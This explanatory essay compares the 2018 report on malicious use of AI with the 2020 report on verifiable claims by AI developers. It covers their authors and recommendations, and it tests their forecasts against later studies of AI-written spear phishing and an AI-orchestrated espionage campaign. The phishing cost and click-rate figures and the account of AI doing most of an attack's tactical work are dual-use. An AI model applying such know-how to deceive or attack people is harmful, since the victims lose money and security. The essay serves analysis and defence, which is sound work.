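# The 2018 report on malicious use of AI and the 2020 report on verifiable claims about AI development

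## What the two reports are and why they were written

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018) and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020) are two long reports about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and what researchers, companies and governments might do about them. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin led the writing of both, each time with a large group of co-authors and after an expert workshop. Brundage was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when the first report came out and at the AI company OpenAI by the second; Avin was at Cambridge. The 2018 report is about people who use AI to attack others, while the 2020 report is about the organisations that build AI and how outsiders could check what they say about their own work.

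### The 2018 report and intentional harm

Brundage and colleagues posted the first report on 20 February 2018, a year after a two-day workshop in Oxford. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, describes it as 100 pages long, with 26 authors from 14 institutions. Brundage and colleagues wanted to know how to "forecast, prevent, and (when necessary) mitigate" the harm that malicious uses of AI could do. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they looked at harm from the victim's side. A government that uses AI to spy on its dissidents therefore counts, even if it thinks its motives are good. So do criminals who train a machine to hack or trick people, and militants who arm a consumer drone. OpenAI, one of the participating organisations, wrote in its announcement, *Preparing for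 malicious uses of AI* (2018), that AI makes many existing attacks cheaper, makes new ones possible, and makes attacks harder to trace to their source.

Brundage and colleagues wrote the 2018 report because they thought nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent as a whole. Writing on the social effects of AI had focused on unintended harm, such as algorithmic bias, where a system treats some groups worse than others. Research on AI safety was also about unintended harm. Malicious use had come up in a congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a report from the US Department of Homeland Security, and Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had covered similar topics in 2017 from the standpoint of American national security.

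Security researchers had been studying particular attacks for years before the 2018 report. Its bibliography includes a 2012 paper on corrupting the data from which a system learns and a 2016 conference talk on automated phishing over Twitter. The report added an overview, written for people who fund, publish or regulate AI as well as for specialists.

A second worry from the workshop was that policymakers who understood little of the technology might write bad rules, while researchers might avoid the subject for fear that discussing malicious use would tarnish their field, cost it funding or bring regulation too early. These problems would reinforce each other, since rules get worse when experts stay silent.

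### Three research communities

The gap is easier to understand given who was working on the harms of AI. *AI safety* is research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend, without unintended harm. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people, and to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned such fears into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by a shortcut its designers never wanted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that much of its work circulates as preprints and blog posts. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised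 in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes a close-knit network that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

*AI ethics and accountability research* covers bias, privacy, power and redress in the use of AI, and how to hold AI's makers to account. Its practitioners draw on applied ethics and the social study of science, and they usually start from harm that people already suffer. Since 2018 the field has had two main conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency).

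*Computer security* deals with deliberate attacks. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use the example of sending a message to show how this differs from guarding against accidents. To catch accidental garbling, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the text. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) also point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a fault that would occur by accident once in a million runs can occur every time if an attacker controls the trigger. Security specialists therefore plan for the worst case, using methods such as mock attacks and rewards for reported flaws.

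Two recent studies suggest that AI safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 papers and classed 95% as disengaged from the other field. However, the first study sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had papers in both fields. In the second study, a paper on loan decisions may ignore AI safety only because its subject is loans. Most of the papers also postdate the 2018 report, so they are at best indirect evidence about the years when Brundage and Avin were convening their workshops.

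The term "AI safety" has also broadened since 2018, when malicious use was still a related but separate subject. It now often includes malicious use, and Lin and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 as an example.

### The 2020 report and the ethics principles

The second report, posted on 15 April 2020, grew out of a workshop in San Francisco a year earlier. Its title page lists thirty institutions. It examines AI developers themselves, whereas the 2018 report treated them mostly as people whose work a third party might abuse.

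*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report, responded to a wave of ethics principles, public statements in which an organisation commits itself to values such as fairness or privacy. More than 80 AI organisations had issued them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and VentureBeat's *AI researchers propose bias bounties to put ethics principles into practice* also lists the US military. The principles were not binding. It was often unclear what they required of engineers day to day, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company had followed them. Critics accused companies of "ethics washing", or using principles to look responsible without changing what they did. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also cautions that many of the principles came from Western academics and employees of technology companies, and that agreement on the words could hide deeper disagreement.

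*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) compares trust in AI developers with trust in aircraft makers. Passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technology, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of its publicity about safety. The report concedes, in light of recent crashes, that even these need constant watching. It still sees value in principles. A published principle gives critics a standard that the developer has already accepted. *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* (2020), an announcement from Partnership on AI, whose staff helped write the report, also calls principles a step in the right direction.

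The 2020 report calls for *mechanisms*, its general word for processes, systems or approaches that produce evidence about a developer's behaviour or its systems. These would let developers make claims precise enough for others to test. The report opens with examples of who would benefit. A user wants to know how private a translation service is before giving it sensitive documents. A regulator needs to trace the steps that led to a crash by a self-driving car. An academic wants to study large AI systems but lacks the computers that industry has, and a company wonders whether its competitors are cutting corners.

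### The recommendations

Brundage and colleagues made four high-level recommendations in 2018. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* has ten, in three groups.

| Report and group | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| **2018** | 1. Policymakers | Work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses |
| | 2. AI researchers and engineers | Take seriously that their work is dual-use (able to serve beneficial and harmful ends); let this influence priorities and norms; alert those concerned when they foresee harmful applications |
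| | 3. The wider AI community | Identify and import best practices from fields with more mature methods, such as computer security |
| | 4. The wider AI community | Bring more kinds of stakeholders and experts into the discussion |
| **2020: institutions** | 1. A coalition of stakeholders | Set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits by outside parties |
| | 2. Organisations developing AI | Run red teaming exercises (searches for flaws from an attacker's point of view) and share methods and tools |
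| | 3. AI developers | Pilot bounties: payments to outsiders who report bias or safety problems |
| | 4. AI developers | Share more information about AI incidents |
| **2020: software** | 5. Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop requirements for audit trails (logs of how a system was built and operated) in safety-critical uses |
| | 6. Organisations developing AI, and funders | Support research on interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs), with a focus on risk assessment and auditing |
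| | 7. AI developers | Develop, share and use tools for machine learning that protects private data, and measure them against common standards |
| **2020: hardware** | 8. Industry and academia | Develop security features for specialised AI chips, or best practices for using secure hardware |
| | 9. One or more AI labs | Estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail, and report whether others could do the same |
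| | 10. Government funding bodies | Substantially increase funding of computing power for academics, so that they can check industry's claims |

The 2018 list is largely, and deliberately, about who should talk to whom. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes itself as exploratory and favors pointing out areas for study over making "highly specific technical or policy proposals that may not be viable". After the list, it names four areas for research: lessons from computer security, the openness of AI publishing, a culture of responsibility among researchers, and new technical and legal remedies.

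The 2020 report's recommendations are more concrete, and each addresses a stated problem. For instance, it proposes bounties because outsiders had little incentive to look for bias in a company's system and no formal process for reporting what they found. The recommendations are still cautious, though. The report asks for a task force to research audits, a pilot of bounties, and a detailed account of computing power from as few as one lab.

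The grouping follows from the 2020 report's definition of an AI system as software that runs on physical hardware under the direction of people in an institution. A claim can fail at any of these levels. Good privacy software offers little protection if an intruder can read the data off the chip, or if a manager can tell the staff to switch the software off.

### What the authors left out

Brundage and colleagues confined the 2018 report to AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, so its main forecasts run only to early 2023. They considered cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. They excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment. They also excluded threats that arise among parties who mean no harm, such as competing developers who skimp on safety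 to stay ahead, or a conflict that spirals out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. They called the excluded threats "real, important, and urgent" and left them for further study.

This distinction was sensible for a first survey, but it is hard to apply in some cases. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" notes that surveillance tools can be used to catch terrorists or to oppress ordinary citizens. Often only the intention behind a use decides whether it belongs in the report, and intentions are hard for outsiders to determine.

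*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in 2020, takes up the race between developers, which the 2018 report had excluded. The race is a main reason it gives for wanting claims that others can verify, because a company that can check its rivals' precautions is under less pressure to drop its own. The report covers claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, which its authors say they chose because of their own backgrounds. They had set out to write about trust in AI development generally and narrowed the subject as reviewers commented on drafts. The recommendations do not deal directly with a developer's values, its consultation of the people its systems affect or the redress it offers them, though the authors thought these mattered to trustworthiness too. They also did not expect verification to be enough without regulation.

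### Practices from computer security

Both reports borrow heavily from computer security. The third recommendation of the 2018 report explicitly calls for this, and the workshop participants considered red teaming clearly worth importing. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues also asked whether software companies' "bug bounties", cash rewards for outsiders who report flaws, should extend to AI. Elsewhere they raised the possibility of building security features into AI chips. The 2020 report includes all three ideas, as recommendations 2, 3 and 8, but broadens the bounties. The 2018 report discusses rewards for reporting exploits, which are ways of breaking into or misleading a system. Under the 2020 proposal, someone who showed that a hiring tool disadvantages women could also claim a payment. The proposals for auditing draw instead on finance and air travel.

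Borrowing from the security field suits the subject of the 2018 report better, because security specialists assume that somebody is trying to defeat the system, and malicious use of AI involves such a person. The 2020 report deals with companies' claims about their AI development, and a company that is careless is not an attacker. Still, security specialists are familiar with the problem an outsider faces in judging a company's claims without relying on its goodwill.

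It is debatable how much AI red teaming has adopted from the older practice of security red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats it as a specialised form of that practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a "critical disconnect" between the two, in which AI teams look for technical flaws in models and neglect the people, networks and hardware around them.

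## Who took part in the workshops and who wrote the reports

Each report began with a meeting of about three dozen people, and who was invited strongly influenced what the report covered. Both reports list their attendees, so readers can check who came and which of them helped write the report.

### The Oxford workshop

The first meeting, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", took place in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage and Avin chaired it. The organisers were Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Avin worked, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to CSER, the organisers invited experts in computer security, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The topics included automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons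 and the politics of who owns and regulates advanced AI.

The first day began with talks on computer security, AI and robotics, which focused on risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon the attendees split into groups to discuss how attacks might unfold, and then how to defend against them. A smaller group returned the next day. Brundage and colleagues write in an appendix that this group agreed the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable to help the writers decide what to focus on. The appendix doesn't give the vote counts, so readers can't tell how widely each proposal was supported.

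The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for a company's employee to talk about weaknesses in its products, but it also hides how opinion was divided. The report still mentions a few disagreements. Many attendees doubted that anyone could prove mathematically that a complex modern AI system will behave as intended. Some thought the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that supply it. Brundage and colleagues mention this view but do not pursue it, because they had confined the report to direct malicious use.

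Two months after the 2018 report came out, Brundage described its method on Y Combinator's podcast *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018). People from computer security, AI and other areas gave their best guesses about what was possible, then ranked the risks and discussed what to do. This was looser than a formal forecasting exercise, in which each expert gives a probability that others can score later. It suited a first survey of the subject but makes the report's predictions harder to grade.

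Writing the report took another year. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors worked from the workshop notes and their own research, then sent a draft to everyone who had attended and to some additional experts. Deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, became a public scandal during the drafting, and Brundage told Y Combinator that the writers added something about them late in the process. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded part of the work with a grant.

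The organisers had promised a research agenda, but the report is a general survey, with the open research questions in a second appendix. CSER's website lists the report under "Peer-reviewed paper", though the only review Brundage and colleagues describe is the circulation of the draft.

### From attendees to authors

The 2018 report has 26 authors, 16 of whom were among the 36 people who attended the workshop in Oxford. The ten who did not attend include Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame, who had published on software that learns to disguise malware, and Gregory Allen, whose 2017 study with Taniel Chan had covered similar topics. On the day the report came out, Vice confused the authors with the attendees, reporting that 26 leading AI researchers had met in Oxford.

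Ten of the 36 people on the attendance list worked at FHI or CSER, the organisers' own institutes. Another seven worked at AI companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind). Three came from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Open Philanthropy Project, which belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Twelve worked elsewhere in universities, in fields including law, political science and computer security. The last four came from a digital rights group (the Electronic Frontier Foundation), a defence think tank, a biosecurity organisation and a venture capital firm. The organisers had invited experts in law enforcement, but no police force or government agency is among the listed employers.

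The 2018 report's author list is even more concentrated. Of the 26 authors, eleven listed FHI or CSER as an affiliation and three listed OpenAI, so these three organisations account for more than half. All the institutions on the title page are British or American.

### The San Francisco workshop

The second project began with a white paper that set out several dimensions of trust in AI development, including audits by outside parties, machine learning that protects private data, and secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor that shield the code and data inside them. The organisers invited experts in these dimensions to a workshop in April 2019. Thirty-five people attended from universities, company laboratories and civil society groups. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and campaigners, credits its employee Jingying Yang with helping to host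 the workshop and to broaden participation in the report.

This sequence shaped the recommendations. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* focuses mostly on mechanisms that its authors knew well and for which the workshop had identified practical next steps. The workshop was less likely to include an expert on a subject missing from the white paper, so that subject was less likely to be among the ten recommendations.

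Brundage, Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger led the writing of the 2020 report as its corresponding authors. Only Brundage and Avin had attended the workshop. Specialists drafted the subsections on mechanisms they knew, and the text then changed a lot in response to comments and shifts in framing. After the first round, the corresponding authors looked for new co-authors with expertise the workshop had lacked. Outside reviewers checked particular portions for clarity and accuracy, but nobody formally peer reviewed the whole report.

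Drafting in modules lets someone who understands each topic write about it, but it works less well for deciding which topics matter most. The 2020 report says it is uncertain which claims about AI are most important to verify, and it "strongly suspect[s]" that some combination of its mechanisms is necessary.

Even with the new authors, the group lacked some of the expertise needed to cover trust in general. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites a framework that divides trustworthiness into benevolence, integrity and ability, and judging a company's benevolence takes different skills from designing a secure chip. In response to outside reviewers, the authors kept cutting the scope to "stay in our lane," as they put it, and one of these cuts narrowed the subject from trust in general to verifiable claims.

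### Counting the people and the institutions

Sources differ on how many authors and institutions contributed to the 2020 report. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms* (2020) gives 58 experts, though the same page lists 59 names. Partnership on AI counts "over 50 authors" and, in one announcement, gives both "more than 26 institutions" and "over two dozen". A French archive's record of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* has 59 authors and 26 affiliations. The correct number of authors is 59, as listed on the title page. The title page also lists 30 affiliations, but several of these are parts of others. For instance, FHI belonged to Oxford, and Google Brain and Google Research appear separately.

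The number of organisations behind the 2018 report is ambiguous in the same way. Its title page lists 17, but the usual figure of 14 is right if research centres count as part of their universities.

| | 2018 report | 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Oxford, 19–20 February 2017 | San Francisco, April 2019 |
| Named attendees | 36 | 35 |
| Authors | 26 | 59 |
| Authors who had attended | 16 | 14 |
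| Authors who had not attended | 10 | 45 |
| Affiliations on the title page | 17 | 30 |
| The same, with centres and company units merged | 14 | About two dozen |

Most of the 2018 report's authors had attended the workshop in Oxford, but only a quarter of the 2020 report's authors had attended the one in San Francisco.

Ten people attended both workshops: Amanda Askell, Avin, Brundage, Jack Clark, Peter Eckersley, Ben Garfinkel, Tim Hwang, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Helen Toner and Andrew Trask. The two reports have 75 different authors between them, ten of whom worked on both. Six people (Avin, Brundage, Clark, Eckersley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner) attended both workshops and wrote both reports.

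The fields represented at the workshops changed more than the core group of attendees did. The Oxford attendees included Paul Scharre, Heather Roff and Ulrike Franke, who worked on drones and autonomous weapons, and the computer security researcher Ross Anderson. None of the four attended the San Francisco workshop, although Scharre co-wrote the 2020 report. The list of San Francisco attendees gives only names, but the report's title page, a year later, lists employers for 14 of them. Four worked at OpenAI and four at Partnership on AI. Another, Heidy Khlaaf, worked at Adelard, a consultancy that assesses the safety of engineered systems. No one in Oxford obviously represented that field.

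The newsletter Dynamically Typed said of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, "That's a lot of authors and institutions." Ten people co-wrote both reports, and four of them changed employers in between. Brundage moved from FHI to OpenAI, Eckersley from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to Partnership on AI, and both Toner and Carrick Flynn to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Such moves can add institutions to the list without adding new people, so a long list can overstate how independent the people on it are.

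### What it meant to be an author

Neither report's long author list is a list of endorsements. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists as authors people who contributed substantive ideas or work, which could mean reviewing a single section, according to a note on its title page. Only the primary and corresponding authors are assumed to endorse the whole report. After the first five, the names run roughly in order of contribution. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, is 58th of 59, so his name is weak evidence that he supports any particular recommendation.

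According to the appendix to the 2020 report, the number of authors and the breadth of the subject made it hard for the lead writers to ensure that everyone fully supported all the content at every stage, so they used footnotes where they needed to clarify who supported what.

Brundage and colleagues were less formal about this in 2018. They noted in a footnote that not all workshop participants necessarily endorse all the findings, and in the closing analysis they acknowledged "many disagreements between the co-authors", without saying who disagreed about what. They argued that the disagreements should not delay precautions, since many would last until more evidence came in. That is reasonable for recommendations as mild as closer collaboration between policymakers and researchers, but it would be a weak basis for anything burdensome, because readers cannot see how many of the 26 co-authors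 would have backed it.

### Accountability researchers and other missing voices

Both workshops drew heavily on AI safety and computer security, and less on AI ethics and accountability research. The clearest representative of that research at the 2017 workshop was Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who became an author of the 2018 report, listed 24th of 26 in order of contribution. Its smaller role is perhaps unsurprising in a report about deliberate attacks, but the 2020 report is about holding AI developers to their commitments, which is much closer to what accountability researchers study.

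At least three of them were in San Francisco: Joshua Kroll, William Isaac and Genevieve Fried. None became an author, but Isaac and Fried commented on drafts, as did Rumman Chowdhury and Madeleine Clare Elish, who had not attended. Kroll is not listed as a commenter, though *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites one of his papers among critiques of transparency as an ideal for technical systems. Bryson had no named role in the second project. The report's opening paragraph cites two annual reports by the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI, but no author lists AI Now as an affiliation.

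Employers and names are a crude guide to what people know, and several of the 59 authors worked on neighbouring subjects, such as Gillian Hadfield on law and Ruth Fong on interpretability. Ideas from accountability research also reached the text. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* concedes in its conclusion that exposing a false claim may change nothing, because the people AI harms often lack the power to resist it, and it cites AI Now on who those people tend to be. But being cited gives researchers no chance to object to a draft, and those who comment on one may still have no say over the final text. The report left topics central to accountability research outside its scope, such as redress and the consultation of affected communities. More authors from that field might have fought to keep them.

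In the 2018 Y Combinator podcast, a year before the San Francisco workshop, Brundage praised the research community around fairness, accountability and transparency for "a ton of awesome work", so ignorance of that community does not explain the imbalance. The white paper's choice of topics may explain part of it. The 2020 authors do not say whether they invited other accountability researchers who declined.

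The 2020 report contains the most detailed criticism of the guest list for its San Francisco workshop. Fewer than a third of the attendees, at most 11 of the 35, were women, and none belonged to trans or non-binary communities. People of color were under-represented, especially women of color. The report notes that many women of color had relevant expertise on trust in AI development. Its writers also wished for more people from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and a wider range of countries, politics, philosophies and religions. They published this account partly to help others who plan similar projects. The authors added later widened the range of countries only a little. Institutions in France, Switzerland and the Netherlands joined those in Britain, the United States and Canada, and every university on the title page is in Europe or North America.

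The appendix does not discuss how heavily AI companies were represented. Ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, five listed a part of Google and one listed Intel. Two of the five corresponding authors, Brundage and Krueger, were at OpenAI, and Wang did part of the work while there. This is a conflict of interest in a report on how outsiders might check AI developers, but it was also useful, because people inside a company know which records it keeps and which checks its engineers would find workable. OpenAI said on publication that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

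The risk is that insiders prefer remedies their employers find acceptable. Belfield, an academic and one of the lead writers, told the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that almost all AI developers want to act responsibly but had lacked concrete steps to take. Most of the ten recommendations offer companies tools, as a writer with that belief would. A writer who doubted the companies' motives would probably have begun with legal duties, which the 2020 report's writers also thought necessary but left largely to others.

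## How the 2018 report expected AI to change attacks, and what has happened

Brundage and colleagues started from six properties of AI and reasoned about how each would change attacks. When they published the report in February 2018, they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, so their forecasts rest on this reasoning and on experiments by security researchers, and later events are a fair test of both.

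### From properties of AI to predictions

| Property of AI | What it means | What it does for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | The same knowledge and systems can serve beneficial and harmful ends | Tools built for honest purposes also work for attacks |
| Efficiency and scalability | A trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can do the task many times over | Attacks cost less, so more of them are worthwhile |
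| Exceeding human ability | A system may do a task better than any person could | Some attacks become possible for the first time |
| Anonymity and psychological distance | The attacker needs no contact with the victim | Attackers run less risk of exposure and feel less for their victims |
| Rapid diffusion | Others can often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks | More people gain the ability to attack |
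| New vulnerabilities | AI systems make mistakes that a human never would | AI systems themselves become targets |

Facial recognition illustrates efficiency and scalability. A trained system can monitor a camera feed for much less than an analyst's wage, and copies of it can monitor thousands of feeds at once. Efficiency here refers only to the trained system. Brundage and colleagues noted that people still learned most tasks with far less data and time than machines needed.

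They predicted three changes based on these properties. Existing threats would expand, because cheaper attacks would let more people attack more often and target victims who were not worth the effort before. New threats would also appear. For example, most people cannot convincingly imitate a stranger's voice, and no team of humans could steer every drone in a large swarm, but software might do both. The typical attack would also become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

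The claim that people will do more of something when it gets cheaper is hard to dispute, but the claim about psychological distance is more speculative. Brundage and colleagues noted that military drone operators, who watch their targets on a screen and pull the trigger themselves, often develop post-traumatic stress. They inferred that attackers who let a machine pull the trigger too would feel less and so attack more readily. But the operators' distress also shows that being thousands of miles away did not make killing easy for them, and the report gives no evidence about people who delegate the whole act.

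The three predictions also applied only if nobody developed adequate defences, which makes them harder to test. If an attack never became common, the forecast may have been wrong, or defenders may have prevented it.

### Targeted phishing

The report's main worked example is phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get information or money from the victim. Most phishing messages are generic, and senders rely on sending many of them. *Spear phishing* uses details about the victim, such as an employer or a hobby. It works better but takes skilled labour, since someone has to choose the victims, research them and write a plausible message to each.

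Brundage and colleagues described this trade-off in words, but it can also be written as a formula. Suppose an attacker sends *N* messages, each of which costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and each success is worth *v*. If setting up the attack costs *F*, the profit is *N* × (*pv* − *c*) − *F*. Generic phishing has a tiny *p* and a tiny *c*. Spear phishing has a much larger *p*, but its *c* is so high that it is profitable only against valuable victims. If software can do the research and writing, *c* falls while *p* stays high, and people with little worth stealing become worthwhile targets.

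The evidence available in 2018 came mainly from the security company ZeroFox. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, which Seymour and Tully presented at a conference in 2016, describes a program that chose Twitter users, inferred their interests from their public posts, and sent each one a tailored post with a link. In tests on 90 users, its success rate, measured by clicks on the link, was between 30% and 66%. Seymour and Tully compared this with the 5–14% that others had reported for mass phishing, and with 45% for large-scale manual spear phishing.

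The range is so wide because the higher figure includes clicks of unknown origin, some of which may have come from bots. According to the slides for Seymour and Tully's talk, the 90 recipients had all used the hashtag #cat, and after two days 27 clicks (30%) had demonstrably come through Twitter, so 30% is the safer figure. The slides also describe a two-hour contest between the program and a person. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks (about 25%), while the program reached 819 and got 275 (34%).

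The contest overstates the program's advantage, because its human opponent copied and pasted messages rather than researching each target as a careful spear phisher would. Twitter also suited the software of the time. Seymour and Tully remarked that its users tolerated broken English, and that an earlier program for writing emails had drawn only 2 responses from 41 messages. The experiment showed that a machine could personalise messages on Twitter with little effort, but showing the same for email took better language models.

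### Phishing experiments since 2018

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared phishing emails written by the language model GPT-4 with ones that people designed by following rules about what makes an email believable. GPT-4's emails got 30–44% of recipients to click, more than generic phishing (19–28%) but far fewer than the human-designed emails (69–79%). When people and GPT-4 worked together, the rate was 43–81%.

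A year later the gap had closed, at least in a small study. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56% for emails from the same system with some human help. The AI's research on the participants was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal article on the work, reports the same click rates.

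The tie between experts and AI is limited evidence that they are equally skilled. Each group had about 25 people, so one click changed a group's rate by about four percentage points. Heiding and colleagues also compared AI emails tailored to each person with a single email that the experts wrote for their whole group, offering a research collaboration that would suit students and academics in any field. The human score was also lower than in 2023, so the AI's improvement explains only part of why the gap narrowed.

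In the largest test so far, phishing emails personalised by AI were clearly less effective than those personalised by people. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. The software started with only an email address, searched the web for information about its owner, and wrote a message tailored to that person. About 3.9% of recipients clicked on generic emails, 10.0% on those personalised by AI and 24.2% on those personalised by people. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details and not from the quality of the prose.

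| Study | Participants | Generic | Written by AI | Written or designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour and Tully, 2016 (Twitter) | 90 | Not tested | 30–66% | Not tested |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Click rates differ so much between studies that only comparisons within a study mean much. In the 2024 experiment, people had volunteered their affiliation and field of study and were expecting an email. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the 2026 experiment, explains in *AI Goes Phishing* that the recipients knew they were in a study and had all had security training. The researchers also used only simple language models that they could run on their own machines. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, which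 seems right because a criminal could use a stronger model on people with no training. The reported size of the effect also varies. The paper puts the click rate for the AI's personalised emails at 2.74 times the rate for generic ones, BIFOLD's summary puts it at 2.4 times, and the two headline rates give a ratio of about 2.6.

People with a low to medium amount of public information about them were the most likely to click, which complicates the expectation that more finely targeted emails always work better.

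The cost per click matters more to the 2018 report's argument than the click rate. Czybik and colleagues estimate that personalising an email with AI cost about $0.03, or roughly 30 cents per click. Emails written by people got more than twice as many clicks, but to match AI's cost per click, people would have had to research and write each email for about 7 cents. Criminals who will take anyone's money therefore have no reason to pay a person to write the emails, though a spy who needs to fool one particular official still will. Brundage and colleagues predicted this shift. Heiding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, estimating that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for attackers who target many people, provided they recover the cost of building the system.

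All of these experiments measure clicks, which are only the beginning of an attack. They also show only what attackers could do, without measuring real attacks. Reports of phishing to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, according to figures that Heiding and colleagues cite, but the totals do not separate messages written with AI from the rest.

### Digital attacks outside the laboratory

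Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make a difference in computer attacks first, because criminals were already organised, short of skilled labour and quick to adopt new technology. They cited a 2017 survey at a security conference, in which 62% of respondents thought attackers would be using AI within a year. But they also described a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which programs attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. The winner later did badly against human experts.

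Two of the report's hypothetical stories illustrate how AI might change attacks. In one, an administrator of security robots sees an advertisement for model trains, her hobby, and opens a brochure that an AI system helped tailor to her, which steals her password. In the other, criminals use AI to find flaws in software and release a program that infects hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people pay a ransom of €300. Well-maintained computers mostly withstand the attack, but old phones and cheap household gadgets do not. The report says that some of its stories might never happen.

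The first publicly documented attack in which AI did most of the work was reported in November 2025, about seven years after the date by which most of the survey's respondents had expected attackers to be using AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which the company's own investigators found and stopped. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) reports that hackers whom Anthropic believed to be working for the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations and broke into some of them, and that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

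This goes far beyond the 2016 contest, although the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI that the hackers used. Anthropic can see activity that outsiders cannot, but it supplied both the description of the attack and the estimate of how much the AI did.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used software originally meant for testing defences. One such tool was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

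The NCSC's account closely fits the first of the report's three changes. It found that the software worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Cheap and capable AI models that anyone can download had helped to spread it, as the argument from rapid diffusion would suggest. But the agency also stressed that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that had been out of reach before. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC similarly says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

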